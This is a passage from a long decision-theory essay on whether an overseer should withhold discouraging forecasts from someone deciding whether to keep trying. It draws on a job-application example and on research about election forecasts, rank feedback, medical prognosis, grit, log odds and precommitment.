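| Failure | Withholding | Lying | Reliable overseer with shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a better route | Yes | Yes | Disappears |
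| Controller reads the filter | Yes | Yes | Disappears, since silence conceals nothing useful |
| Serves confidence instead of success | Yes | Yes | Disappears |
| Needs more falsehoods for protection | Only if questions force a lie | Yes | Disappears |
| Nobody checks the overseer | Yes | Yes | Remains, because someone has to establish that it is reliable |
| Prevents quitting when quitting is right | Often only delays it | Yes | Disappears |

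An overseer may filter badly even if its interests are similar to the controller's. In the two-route example, the overseer gains from hiding the report only once it discounts the controller's effort by almost half. But *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who wants both to inform and to persuade, and finds that even a small wish to persuade can make communication much less accurate if the sender can't commit in advance to how it will choose what to send. The effect of a slight bias therefore depends on how many ways the overseer can select what it passes on.

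As earlier examples showed, even a well-meaning overseer can have a reason to filter if the controller overreacts to bad news or has present bias. A friend who shares the values the applicant holds on Sunday may reasonably keep a 30% forecast from her on Monday. If he is reliable, he will still tell her about a better route she would take, or a chance of success too low to justify spending her evening on it. But if she knows that he always passes on a 60% forecast, she will infer from his silence that the forecast is 30%, and she will stop.

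## What does full disclosure cost in practice?

An overseer that passes on everything it knows avoids most of these failures, because the controller doesn't have to guess what silence means and can look for better routes itself. But full disclosure has drawbacks. The controller has to process information that changes no decision, which takes time and attention. Bad news may also discourage the controller and reduce its effort, and if the controller is a person, it may distress her. Leaving out trivia would save attention but wouldn't make bad news less discouraging or upsetting, so each drawback needs its own evidence.

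### Information that changes no decision

Good's theorem assumes that looking is free, but reading a report takes time. Reading can count as a computation, whose value, as described earlier, is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the time it takes. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) credits this measure to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's theory of *rational metareasoning*, in which the improvement includes what the agent can gain from further computations. The agent performs whichever computation has the highest value, and acts once none has a value above zero.

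In the two-route example, the report that identifies the world raises the controller's average payoff by 5, from 15 to 20. If reading it takes time worth 2, its value is 3 and the controller should read it. Suppose the overseer also knows how many other people have applied. In the favourable world, learning this number changes route A's chance of success from 60% to either 55% or 65%, and in the unfavourable world it changes nothing. A controller that has read the first report will take route A in the favourable world either way and stop in the unfavourable one. Learning the number of applicants therefore doesn't raise its payoff, and if reading it also takes time worth 2, its value is −2.

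With only the first report, the controller averages 18. Adding two facts as useless as the number of applicants lowers that to 14, below the 15 it would get by reading nothing. The controller can't easily skip them because it doesn't know how useful a fact is until it has read it.

*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than they are worth and those that can't make a difference. A program that plays the board game Othello shows how much computation an agent can save by avoiding both. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) calls a future position irrelevant if no change in its estimated value could change which move looks best. Russell's program ignores irrelevant positions and keeps examining others only while the expected benefit justifies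 the time. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, while examining only about a sixtieth as many positions (about 76,000 to 4.6 million). Eight games are too few to show that it was the better player.

An overseer could follow the same rule and leave out whatever can't change the controller's choice, but it would have to know what the controller could choose. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent with three options. One is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain option costs 0.2. If the known option is worth 0, the agent does best to investigate the riskier option first, and gains 0.05 on average after costs. If the known option is worth 1, it does best to start with the safer one,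 and gains 0.2 on average after costs. Changing only the known option therefore changes which uncertain option the agent should investigate first. So the friend can't tell which facts about the firm matter most to the applicant without knowing what she would do instead of applying.

The friend could also go wrong by judging facts one at a time. When the known option is worth 0, an agent that gives up 0.2 to investigate the safer option gains nothing if it must then choose. If it can go on to investigate the riskier option whenever the safer one turns out badly, the same first step has a small positive value, 0.0125. Hay and colleagues find that a rule that treats each computation as the last tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one discovery to change an agent's mind. An overseer that checks whether each fact would change anything on its own will leave out facts that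 matter only in combination.

There is still a limit to how much an agent should find out. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, in expectation, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If the state of the world is all there is to discover in the two-route example, perfect information is worth 5. At 0.5 per inquiry, the controller should make no more than ten inquiries on average. It may sometimes make many more, because evidence that stays mixed can leave the decision open for a long time.

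None of this justifies hiding discouraging news in particular. News that would make the controller stop is relevant because it changes the controller's decision. The friend can reasonably leave out the number of other candidates because the applicant is busy, but that doesn't excuse withholding the manager's preference, which would change how she spends her whole evening.

### Election forecasts and voting

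Some of the best-documented experiments on discouragement concern elections, where a forecast can tell people that their effort won't matter. In a standard model of voting, a person votes if

*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*.

Here *P* is the probability that her vote decides the result, *B* is how much she benefits if her side wins, *D* is what she gets from doing her civic duty, and *C* is the cost of going to vote. A forecast that either side is almost certain to win lowers *P*.

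Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) tested this with a game in *Projecting Confidence*. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them at random to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1. Members of the winning team gained $2 and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, each player saw each team's projected vote share and chance of winning. The players thought these figures came from a poll, but the researchers had drawn them at random.

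People voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. A 20-point move lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 40-point move by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect. Westwood and colleagues also found no evidence that it mattered which team was ahead, so players who expected to win easily seem to have been as likely to stay out as those who expected to lose. The forecasts apparently discouraged people by suggesting that their vote wouldn't count, rather than that they would probably lose.

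In money terms, most of the votes that the forecasts discouraged were not worth casting. Winning instead of losing made a difference of $4, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the round. In a sizable group, that happens only when the race is very nearly even. A vote with a 5% chance of being decisive would return 20 cents on average. The players as a whole also lost nothing when somebody abstained, since one team's winnings were the other's losses and every vote used up a dollar.

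The players don't seem to have worked this out. In one follow-up, the researchers told 238 people that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members. In another, with 662 people, the groups had between 4 and 21. Group size made no difference to how people responded, though a vote is far more likely to be decisive among four people than among five hundred. They appear to have relied on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter. That gave roughly the right answer in this game, but it could easily give the wrong one where a small chance of making a difference is worth a lot.

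Full disclosure may do harm in a national election. The blog post *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) argues that someone who votes for the good of the country should count a benefit that grows with the population. The probability of casting the deciding vote shrinks at about the same rate, so the product stays roughly constant, and a vote can be worth casting even among millions. A forecast that persuades such a person to stay home may therefore do more harm than good.

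It is less certain whether forecasts have this effect outside the laboratory. Westwood and colleagues also surveyed 4,151 people about an imaginary Senate race, and about 93% said they would vote whatever forecast they saw. Oleg Urminsky commented on the blog post that he and Lucy Shen had also found no significant effect on voting intentions in four similar studies with 854 people (*p* = .13). One reply in defense of the game was that saying one will vote takes no effort, so a survey in which nearly everybody says yes can't detect a fall. That seems right, but it leaves the game as the main evidence. A sample of 854 is also too small to rule out an effect of a few points, which could matter in a close election.

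Some evidence comes from real elections. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. Studies generally found small effects when American television networks announced a winner while people in the western states were still voting. Postcards telling people that a race was close had no detectable effect, but nobody knows how many recipients read them.

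The survey also suggests why a stated chance of winning can discourage people more than a forecast vote share does. People who read that a candidate was expected to get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%. Those who read the equivalent forecast, that she had an 87% chance of winning, expected her to get 64.6%, which would be a landslide. They overestimated her vote share even though they put her chance of winning at only 70%, which partly supports the forecaster Nate Silver's objection that people in the experiment were underconfident, not overconfident. Showing people the vote share instead doesn't leave them better informed overall, because those who saw "55%" put her chance of winning at 60%, even further from the 87% forecast.

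### Telling people how they rank

A forecast is an estimate of how an attempt will end. A rank shows how well someone is doing compared with others, and she may use it to judge her own ability. Employers and schools often have this information and have to decide whether to share it.

In 1990, a school in the Basque Country began telling students how they compared with their classmates, almost by accident. Its office had started using a new computer program for report cards, and for one year the cards showed each student's average grade next to the class average. Azmat and Iriberri (2010), in *The Importance of Relative Performance Feedback Information*, followed 1,313 students over several years. Grades rose by 5% in the year of the new cards and went back down when the school dropped the comparison. The school graded students on their own work, not on a curve, so nobody needed to beat a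 classmate to do well.

Azmat and Iriberri compare two explanations. If students are competitive by nature, everyone should work harder after seeing the class average, either to get ahead or to stay there. If students use the average to judge their own ability, and able students gain more from effort, then the best should work harder and the weakest should give up. The results fit the first explanation. Grades rose throughout the class, and most among the strongest and the weakest students. The weakest students improved even though they had received the sort of news that an overseer might want to hide.

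The teachers could have produced this result by marking more generously, but the same students also did better in national exams that outsiders graded. Parental pressure is harder to rule out, because parents had to sign the report cards. The effect was significant only in the first and last years of the four-year course. The study also covered only one school in one year, without random assignment, so some other change that year could have contributed.

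University students responded differently. In an experiment reported by Azmat, Bagues and colleagues (2011) in *What you don’t know... Can’t hurt you?*, students who were told their position in the grade distribution every six months for three years passed fewer exams and got lower grades than students who weren't told. A later draft, *What you know can’t hurt you (for long)* (Azmat, Bagues and colleagues, 2015), describes the harm as short-term.

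According to the later draft, the students had underestimated their position, so on average the news was good. Their results may have slipped because they learned they were already doing well enough and could relax, rather than because they were discouraged. Bénabou and Tirole predict this effect for a student who only needs to pass. An overseer who wanted to prevent it would have to hide good news.

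Paid workers have also done worse after learning their rank. In *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, Barankay ran an experiment on a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told some workers how their performance compared with that of others doing the same task. Compared with a control group, these workers were less likely to return for more work, and less productive when they did. Their rank had no effect on their current or future pay, so they seem to have been responding to the comparison itself. Barankay's *Rank Incentives*, a later experiment with full-time employees, starts from the idea that rank can affect effort through a person's self-image.

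The number of people who see a rank can also matter. *Performance Ranks, Conformity, and Cooperation* describes a long experiment at a sweater factory that compared workers who learned their rank privately with workers whose rank was public. Private ranks had no effect on productivity, but public ranks lowered it. The paper attributes the drop to workers holding back to fit in with their friends. These workers may have believed they could produce more.

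| Who received the information | What they learned | Could they easily stop? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in a voting game (Westwood and colleagues) | Their team's chance of winning | Yes, by not voting | Voted less when the race was uneven |
| High-school students (Azmat and Iriberri) | The class average | No | Grades rose by 5% |
| University students (Azmat and colleagues) | Their position in the grade distribution | Partly | Results fell for a time |
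| Online workers (Barankay) | Their rank | Yes, by not returning | Fewer came back, and they produced less |
| Factory workers (*Performance Ranks, Conformity, and Cooperation*) | Their rank, in private | Only by leaving the job | No change |

Whether people were competing for a prize may explain the results from the school and the voting game, but it doesn't explain why Barankay's workers, who weren't competing for anything, still did less. In a contest with a single prize, someone far behind has little to gain from another hour's work, and someone far ahead has little to lose by taking it off. Azmat and Iriberri note that research on contests is divided, with some experiments finding that everyone works harder after learning the standings and others finding that the leaders slacken and those behind give up. When people are rewarded for their own results, an extra hour brings the same reward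 wherever they stand.

An explanation based on how easily people can stop fits the results somewhat better. A fifteen-year-old who learns that she is below average still has to attend class and sit the exam, so she may as well try to catch up. An equally disappointed online worker can close the page. Azmat and Iriberri mention a study by Blanes i Vidal and Nossol that is consistent with this explanation, in which employees in an ordinary workplace worked harder once they could see the full ranking. If this is right, the controller in the two-route example is more like the online worker than the student, because it can always stop.

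These studies differ in too many ways to establish this, though. An experiment could test it by giving two groups the same news and letting only one group leave. It would also need to record what people had expected, since the same rank can disappoint one person and relieve another.

### Was the lost effort worth making?

People can do less and be better off, as controllers are in the two-route example when they drop attempts whose chance of success is below their 20% threshold. So an employer who sees output fall after publishing a ranking can't conclude from that alone that the ranking did harm.

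The same comparison would work for an experiment. Let *ΔN* be the number of attempts that people drop after hearing the news and *ΔS* the number of successes lost as a result. If *C* is what an attempt costs them and *V* what a success is worth, the lost effort was worth making on average only if

*ΔS* / *ΔN* > *C* / *V*.

Of these experiments, only the voting game gives enough information to do this, at least approximately, because the researchers set the costs and prizes themselves. The university students passed fewer exams, but the results don't include how many hours of study they saved or what they did with that time. In Barankay's experiment, a worker who leaves a task that pays $5 an hour for one that pays $6 looks the same in the employer's figures as a worker who leaves and earns nothing. The school's good result lacks the same kind of information. A 5% rise in grades is worth having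 if it took a little more concentration, but perhaps not if the students gave up sleep for it.

Mistakes could go unnoticed even in a complete set of figures, because an average combines people who were right to stop with people who weren't. Suppose 100 applicants drop their letters after hearing bad news, 80 of them with a 5% chance of success and 20 with a 50% chance. They lose 14 successes, well under one in five, so by the controller's values in the two-route example they gain 600 by stopping. But the 80 gain 1,200 while the 20 lose 600. An overseer that looked only at the total would see no problem, though it could have told the 20 that their chances were better than they thought.

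The value of giving up also depends on what people do instead. The applicant might use the free evening to apply to another firm, or she might spend it regretting the job she gave up on. A study that followed people only until they stopped trying would not record what they did next.

### Distress

Useful news can still hurt. In the two-route example, the report is worth 5 on average and the news is bad half the time, so the distress would outweigh the benefit only if it came to more than 10 for each piece of bad news. That is half the effort of writing a letter, and the applicant might well feel that bad about a job she wanted very much.

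Much of this distress would come anyway. An applicant in the unfavourable world who hears nothing and sends the letter about sales has a 90% chance of rejection. If rejection hurts as much as hearing the news from her friend, telling her adds distress only in the one case in ten where she would have got the job. In the other nine, it brings the distress forward by a few weeks. His silence may spare her those weeks, but she then writes a letter that will probably fail, and she may be angry if she finds out that he knew.

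People's feelings about information are also a poor guide to its effects on them. The university students who learned their position reported greater satisfaction, though their results fell. At the Basque school, grades rose, but the school took the comparison off report cards, mainly because parents and teachers complained. Choosing feedback by satisfaction would have meant worse results in both cases. Satisfaction matters too, though, and neither set of figures shows how students at the bottom of the class felt when they learned their position.

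A patient whose doctor tells him that a treatment works one time in twenty may still talk as if it will work for him. Bioethicists often distinguish hope from denial, self-deception and unrealistic optimism by asking whether the patient's beliefs are accurate. On that view, a doctor should leave hope alone but correct a false belief, because a patient who misunderstands his chances can't make an informed choice. Other bioethicists argue that a doctor can seldom be sure which of these states a patient is in, and that a false belief often does less harm than critics suppose.

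A patient may believe that his chance of beating the disease is 5% and still talk and feel as though it were much higher, which makes it hard to tell what he believes. The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes people on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon who are frightened even though they know it will hold them. Their fear is a poor guide to what they believe, and what the patient says about beating the disease may be a poor guide too.

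Comparing a patient with others doesn't show whether that patient is too optimistic. Suppose a treatment works for 20% of patients overall, but half of them have a 30% chance and half have a 10% chance. If they all say their chances are above average, a researcher can fairly call the group too optimistic. But half of them are right, and a doctor may not know which half her patient is in.

A false belief may also not affect what the patient decides. Suppose that, by his own values, the treatment is worth having at any chance above 5%. He thinks his chance is 40%, but it is really 10%. If the doctor corrects him, he will choose the same treatment and feel worse, so for that decision the correction has negative value in Russell and Wefald's sense. If his real chance is 2%, the correction spares him chemotherapy he wouldn't want. The bioethicists who defend leaving optimistic patients alone make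 an exception for cases like this, where a patient seriously misunderstands his situation and makes a decision clearly bad for him by his own standards.

This test is flawed because the doctor sees only some of the patient's decisions. A man who thinks he has a 40% chance of survival may have the right treatment and still put off making a will or visiting a brother abroad. He might decide differently if he thought the chance was 10%. A doctor who considers only the treatment will tend to underestimate what the truth is worth to him.

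The argument also covers only how hard a doctor should press the facts on a patient who has already had the chance to hear them and can ask again. It doesn't justify keeping the prognosis from him to begin with. A doctor can respect a patient's hope while helping him move from hoping for a cure to hoping for something he can still reach, such as being at home for his daughter's wedding. Some clinicians call this *regoaling*. He is unlikely to start planning for the wedding while he still expects to be cured by then.

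## Can the controller be told the truth and keep trying?

A patient can stop hoping for a cure and start planning for his daughter's wedding without his doctor hiding anything from him. He has changed his goal, and a controller might be able to do something similar. In the unfavourable world of the two-route example, the controller stops because it believes the report, values success at only five times the effort, and is free to quit. Withholding the report removes the first of these reasons. If the controller had different values or were not free to quit, it could hear the report and still send the letter about engineering.

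### Counting log odds

A year of work that doubles a 1% chance of success still leaves a 98% chance of failure, so it can seem pointless. In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed a different way to measure progress, for people who thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI. According to Ladish's essay *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the proposal is to maximise the *log odds* of survival, partly because people need a goal they can make progress on.

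The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a score in bits:

*L*(*p*) = log₂ [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A rise from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98 and adds about one bit. A rise from 50% to about 67% takes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and also adds one bit, but it brings almost 17 more successes per hundred attempts, compared with one more for the rise from 1% to 2%.

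This way of counting suits improvements that build on each other. Suppose a goal has a 0.1% chance of success, and each of ten improvements would double the odds. Together they raise the chance to about 51%. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds almost 17, but the tenth adds that much only because of the other nine. Someone who judged each improvement by the points it added might never make the first. However, someone who expects to make all ten should put her chance at about 51% from the start, just as the runner in the mountain race should count on choosing well at the second fork. Log odds help people who forget to count later improvements or can't tell how many will follow.

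If each action has a known chance of success, log odds rank the actions in the same order as the chances do. A controller that counts bits will therefore choose route B when it receives the bad news. It will also never stop, because stopping has a 0% chance of success, which is infinitely many bits below any other chance. It gets the same results as a best-action controller and wastes as much effort on very poor chances. A reader of Yudkowsky who stopped wouldn't face an infinite loss, because other people would carry on.

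A controller that is unsure of the chances can rank options wrongly if it averages their log odds. Suppose one plan has an 85% chance of success, and another is equally likely to turn out to have a 60% chance or a 99% chance. The second plan is worse, because it succeeds 79.5% of the time, but its log odds average 3.6 bits, compared with 2.5 for the first. When the chances are small, averaging usually underrates the uncertain plan instead. A plan with a 0.5% chance scores higher than one that is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 1% chance, although the second succeeds slightly more often.

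The same mistake can make a controller avoid information. Suppose route B had a 16% chance in the unfavourable world instead of 18%. The report would raise a best-action controller's overall chance from 35% to 38%. But 35% is −0.89 bits, while the two possible chances with the report, 60% and 16%, average −0.90 bits, so a controller that averages bits would reject the report. Averaging the chances before converting to bits avoids this.

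Very small chances are also hard to estimate, so a person who wants to believe that she has added a bit can easily convince herself that she has. Yudkowsky himself described this fault in *Trying to Try*. One commenter on Ladish's essay defends the proposal by saying that people can sense which of two plans is more "dignified", Yudkowsky's word for adding bits, even when both seem to leave the chance at zero. The commenter accepts that the proposal makes little sense to anyone who doubts this.

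### Playing for the cases one can win

Ladish found talk of dying with dignity depressing and prefers an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She has a better chance if she works out which draws would let her win, called her *outs*, and plans for one of them, even if it is unlikely. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name.

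An agent choosing between actions can safely ignore hopeless cases. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the firm has already filled the job, and the other 20% is split equally between the favourable and unfavourable worlds. Route A's chance of success falls from 35% to 7% and route B's from 9% to 1.8%, so route A is still almost four times as likely to succeed. The applicant can therefore choose her letter by considering only the cases in which a letter could work.

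But she spends the effort in every case, and an attempt with a 7% chance is worth 7 to her and takes 20 in effort. A commenter makes this objection with the example of a drastic action that might be worth taking if it raised the chance of success by 2%, but not if it raised it by only 0.02%. A player who thinks only of her outs will take the action in both cases if she has nothing better.

She also has to consider all her outs together. Suppose the favourable world is only 10% likely. Route A still gives her a 60% chance there, which is her best chance in any single world. But if she plans for that world and takes route A, her overall chance is 15%. Route B gives her 16.2%, because its smaller chance applies in a world that is nine times as likely. A card player can avoid this mistake by counting the cards left in her deck. As several commenters point out, people outside card games rarely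 know all their outs, and a plan built around one can ruin others. For example, an applicant might hear that the manager may be leaving and bet on it by complaining about him to the manager's boss. The applicant then loses every chance that depended on the manager.

Ladish warns against assuming that a particular unlikely scheme will work. The danger grows with each such assumption. If an applicant makes five independent assumptions that are each 30% likely, they will all be true only about one time in 400, and otherwise her plans will be of little use. Ladish advises people who have no outs to look for some, which could lead the applicant to the former colleague she had forgotten. One commenter replies that if the advice is just to learn more about the game, the talk of outs adds nothing.

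### Exchanging probability for utility

A player who concentrates on her outs acts as if they were more likely than they are. Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* shows how an agent can act this way without believing anything false. Let *X* be a state of the world that the agent can't affect. The difference in expected utility between two acts, *α* and *ω*, is

*U*(*α*) − *U*(*ω*) = *P*(*X*) *D*₁ + *P*(not *X*) *D*₂,

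where *D*₁ is how much better *α* is than *ω* if *X* is true, and *D*₂ is how much better it is if *X* is false. If the agent's odds for *X* were *k* times as high, the difference would be

[*k* *P*(*X*) *D*₁ + *P*(not *X*) *D*₂] / [*k* *P*(*X*) + *P*(not *X*)].

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is positive and the same for every pair of acts, so it doesn't affect which act is better. The numerator is what the agent would get by keeping her true probabilities and multiplying every utility in *X* by *k*. So the two changes always lead to the same choice.

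In the unfavourable world, let *X* be the state in which the letter about engineering would win the manager over, which has an 18% chance. Sending the letter is worth 80 if *X* is true and −20 if it isn't, or −2 on average. If the controller multiplies its utilities in *X* by 1.2, the average becomes

0.18 × 96 − 0.82 × 20 = 0.88,

and it sends the letter. A controller with its original values would do the same if it believed the chance was about 21%. The reweighted controller sends the letter while knowing that the chance is 18%.

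One drawback is that the attempt still loses 2 by the controller's original values. The method also works only while the controller is uncertain about which world it is in. Once the report has established that the world is unfavourable, giving that whole world more weight changes nothing, because route B is still worth less than stopping. Giving it no weight is worse. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term *effective disbelief* for making an agent behave as though an event could never happen. In Armstrong's scheme, multiplying the utilities by zero has this effect. A controller that effectively disbelieved in the unfavourable world would take route A if it had no report. If it then learned that it was in the unfavourable world, it would value every outcome there at zero and have no reason to choose one route over the other, or either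 over stopping.

The method can also fail if the agent can make *X* more or less likely. Ordinarily, adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change an agent's choices. But multiplying the utilities in *X* gives her a reason to bring *X* about if they are positive and to prevent it if they are negative. Armstrong considers adding a constant that would make her indifferent to whether *X* happens. Calculating this constant requires her own probability estimates, and later events can make it wrong. If *X* is the result of a coin flip, for example, she may stop being indifferent when someone she dislikes bets on it.

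A commenter asked Armstrong what the method gains if it always produces the same behaviour as a false belief. Armstrong replied that a false belief seemed harder to keep consistent with the agent's other beliefs. The commenter answered that raising the probability of every possible world containing *X* by the same factor keeps the agent's beliefs consistent, just as real evidence for *X* would.

This objection applies to the applicant because if she gives extra weight to everything that would follow from getting the job, she will prepare too little for rejection, as an overconfident person would. Her accurate beliefs protect her from this only if she limits the extra weight to the decision about the letter. Her accurate beliefs also let her answer honestly when someone asks about her chances.

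### Asking for stronger evidence

A controller can keep its values and change how it responds to discouraging evidence. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that people often abandon goals they still value because they have lost confidence, which is different from giving in to temptation. They cite an experiment by Estes and Felker on a spatial reasoning test that men usually do better on than women. The difference effectively disappeared when everyone had to answer every question, which meant nobody could skip one out of self-doubt.

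Morton and Paul define a person's *evidential threshold* as the strength of evidence she needs before she changes her mind. They argue that evidence about a distant goal often supports more than one reasonable forecast. Within that range, a person may use the threshold that best serves her goals, and committing to a goal gives her a reason to raise her threshold. A student who is still choosing a subject might rule out English after one disastrous paper. Once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should not be enough to make her leave. She should still use the result to change how she studies, and eventually lower her forecast sharply if bad results keep coming.

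A high threshold also makes her slower to respond to good news. Morton and Paul think this does little harm, because she is already confident enough to keep trying, and gaining a little undeserved confidence might make her practise less.

This could help the applicant when she hears the rumour that is right seven times in ten. A bad rumour is 7-to-3 evidence for the unfavourable world. If she requires at least 4-to-1 evidence before she revises her forecast, she sends the letter about sales instead of treating the rumour as proof, and her average payoff rises from 12.5 to 15. Two independent bad rumours would together be stronger than 5-to-1 evidence, so she would then revise her forecast.

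Here the threshold corrects a tendency to overreact. An applicant who read rumours correctly would not need it and could do worse with it. If the rumour is right nine times in ten and her threshold is 10 to 1, she ignores news that should have stopped her, and her average falls from 17.5 to 15. Grit also does not help with a report that settles the question. Morton and Paul say that no reasonable threshold lets a person dismiss compelling evidence that success is impossible or highly unlikely.

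It is also difficult to use bad news to improve a plan without letting it lower the forecast. A student can respond to a poor grade by studying differently and still expect to finish her degree in five years. The applicant can't separate her plan from her forecast in this way, because route B is better than route A only if the chance of a favourable world is below about 12%, and in that case neither letter gives her a 20% chance. To switch letters while still expecting a 35% chance, she would have to hold two conflicting opinions about the manager. Morton and Paul object that similar proposals, in which people act on hope while believing something less encouraging, involve keeping "two sets of books".

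*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul's account leaves unclear how a person's reasoning before she commits fits with her reasoning afterwards. The same bad exam result could be enough to keep a student from enrolling in physics on Monday but not enough to make her drop it on Tuesday, once she has enrolled. Morton and Paul do say that a commitment doesn't change the meaning of evidence she already has. An adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes, despite many attempts, can't reasonably expect a world-class running career just because she has decided to pursue one. But a student who expects a bad result next week still has to decide, when she enrols, whether to judge it by the standard she used before committing or the one she will use afterwards.

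Morton and Paul limit their advice to people who can fail without serious harm. A student with little money who stays in a class and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college. They suggest that someone in his position should stay sensitive to signs of failure even after he has committed himself.

### Keeping a second plan

A backup plan reduces the loss from failure, so it can make trying worthwhile even for an agent who knows the truth. Suppose the applicant knows that the world is unfavourable, but the job is worth 150 to her, so that route B is worth 27 − 20 = 7. An application to another firm is worth 10, and its deadline is this week. If she can do only one, she should choose the other firm. But suppose she can get the other firm to wait by giving up 2. She can then send her letter first and apply to the other firm only if she is rejected, which happens 82% of the time.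 Her average payoff is then 7 + 8.2 − 2 = 13.2, which is more than 10, so she should try for the first job.

Arranging the backup makes sense only if she takes the possibility of rejection seriously. If she thought her chance of success was above 80%, she would expect to gain less from the backup than the 2 she must give up for it, so she wouldn't arrange it. Remedies that rely on optimism can therefore discourage people from preparing for failure, which would most harm those who most need a backup.

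Preparing a backup can also take effort away from the main plan. If it distracts the applicant enough to lower her chance from 18% to 15%, her average payoff falls to 9, and she should go straight to the other firm. She should therefore put her full effort into the letter and do only what keeps the second application possible.

Having a backup also doesn't make an attempt worthwhile if it isn't worth making on its own. When the job is worth 100, route B is worth −2 on average, so applying to the other firm immediately is better than sending the letter first, even if applying there later carries no penalty.

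### Putting off the decision to quit

Reconsidering a goal takes time and effort, and can distract a person from pursuing it. Chilcott's essay *Should We Give Up Hope When All Hope Seems Lost?* proposes deciding in advance how long to pursue a goal and not reconsidering until that time is up. In one example, River agrees with their partner that if River hasn't succeeded as an actor by their 32nd birthday, River will sign a mortgage and sell cars with the partner's father. Until then, the couple don't have to argue about it every week.

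Chilcott compares this to an auction in which each person makes one sealed bid. In another example, a prisoner in an abandoned mine looks for a loose stone in the bricked-up exits, and each stone he tests causes him pain. He decides beforehand how many he is willing to test, say 6,032. Even if the next stone would have freed him, he should have no regrets, because he had already decided that testing it wasn't worth the pain.

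Chilcott accepts the objection that the prisoner could decide after each stone whether to test another, because his decision is simple. But Chilcott thinks the strategy suits people like River, whose deliberations are long and use a lot of resources. Whether River should review the decision to continue depends on how likely a review is to find a good reason to quit. Suppose a review uses 1 unit of resources, and finding a good reason to quit would save 20. River should skip the review if the chance of finding one is 2%, because it would save only 0.4 units on average, but do it if the chance is 10%, because it would save 2.

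An agent loses nothing by setting a limit in advance if all it can learn later is that it has failed again, because it can allow for those failures when setting the limit. The applicant to the firm that advertises the same job every month should stop after two rejections, and she could have worked that out before sending the first letter. Setting a limit in advance is riskier for River, because an injury or a good offer of other work could change the decision at any time.

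Chilcott warns against permanently shutting out all further signals. A person who does this has the best possible chance of reaching the goal if it can be reached, but will waste a lifetime if it can't. Chilcott thinks this could still be rational for a cancer patient who cares only about outcomes in which she recovers, because she has nothing to lose by persisting. Few people are in that position, since even a patient with very little hope of recovery may care how she spends her remaining months.

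### Committing before the report arrives

The controller can also give up its freedom to stop by committing, before the overseer discloses the report, to take the better route in whichever world it turns out to be in. It then does as well as a best-action controller, with a 39% chance of success and an average payoff of 19. If it hears the report and stays free to stop, its chance of success is 30% and its average payoff is 20.

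If the overseer would disclose the report anyway, committing to keep trying only lowers the controller's payoff by 1. But an overseer that counts only successes won't disclose the report to a controller that is free to stop, and without the report that controller averages 15. If the controller commits, disclosure makes it more likely to succeed than silence would, so the overseer discloses the report and the controller averages 19, a gain of 4.

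The applicant could offer her friend this bargain by promising to send a letter whatever he tells her. Someone with present bias might benefit from making the promise even if no friend is withholding information, because it would protect them from quitting too soon.

The friend has to believe her promise, though, and once she has heard bad news, stopping is worth 2 more to her than keeping it. She could give him a deposit worth 3, which he returns when she sends the letter. If her best chance were only 1%, breaking the promise would be worth 19 more to her than keeping it, so she would need to risk a larger deposit. In the original example, telling her after she has done the preparation gives the same results as the promise and needs no deposit, because by then route B is worth finishing.

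A promise to try can also leave the applicant worse off. If the favourable world is only 10% likely, the promise is worth 2.2 to her, compared with 0 from silence. But if route B's chance in the unfavourable world were 12% instead of 18%, the promise would be worth −3.2, and she should refuse to make it.

Philosophers have defended more general commitments of this kind. According to Morton and Paul, Michael Bratman thinks people benefit from a habit of not reconsidering their plans unless they meet a significant problem. Lara Buchak treats faith as a commitment to act on a hypothesis without looking for further evidence. She thinks it can be justified if the person is already confident in the hypothesis, the evidence against it is inconclusive, and the commitment has the highest expected value given their attitude to risk.

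Morton and Paul object that people who pursue difficult goals often can't foresee what the pursuit will require, and that someone who avoids evidence can't learn how to improve. The second objection doesn't apply to the applicant's promise, because she reads the report and uses it to choose her letter. The first still applies. If she also learned from the report that engineers must submit a portfolio that takes 60 worth of effort, keeping her promise would mean putting in that effort for an 18% chance of something worth 100.

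### Agreeing when to stop

The applicant can promise less by agreeing with her friend, before he tells her anything, that she will send a letter if her better route has at least a 15% chance of success and otherwise stop. He then tells her the chance of success for each letter instead of just predicting whether she will succeed, because a prediction of failure could come true merely by discouraging her.

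Suppose the better route in the unfavourable world is equally likely to have a 2%, 10% or 18% chance, and the favourable world is as before.

| Agreed rule | Overall chance of success | Applicant's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop below 20% | 30% | 20 |
| Stop below 15% | 33% | 19.7 |
| Never stop | 35% | 15 |

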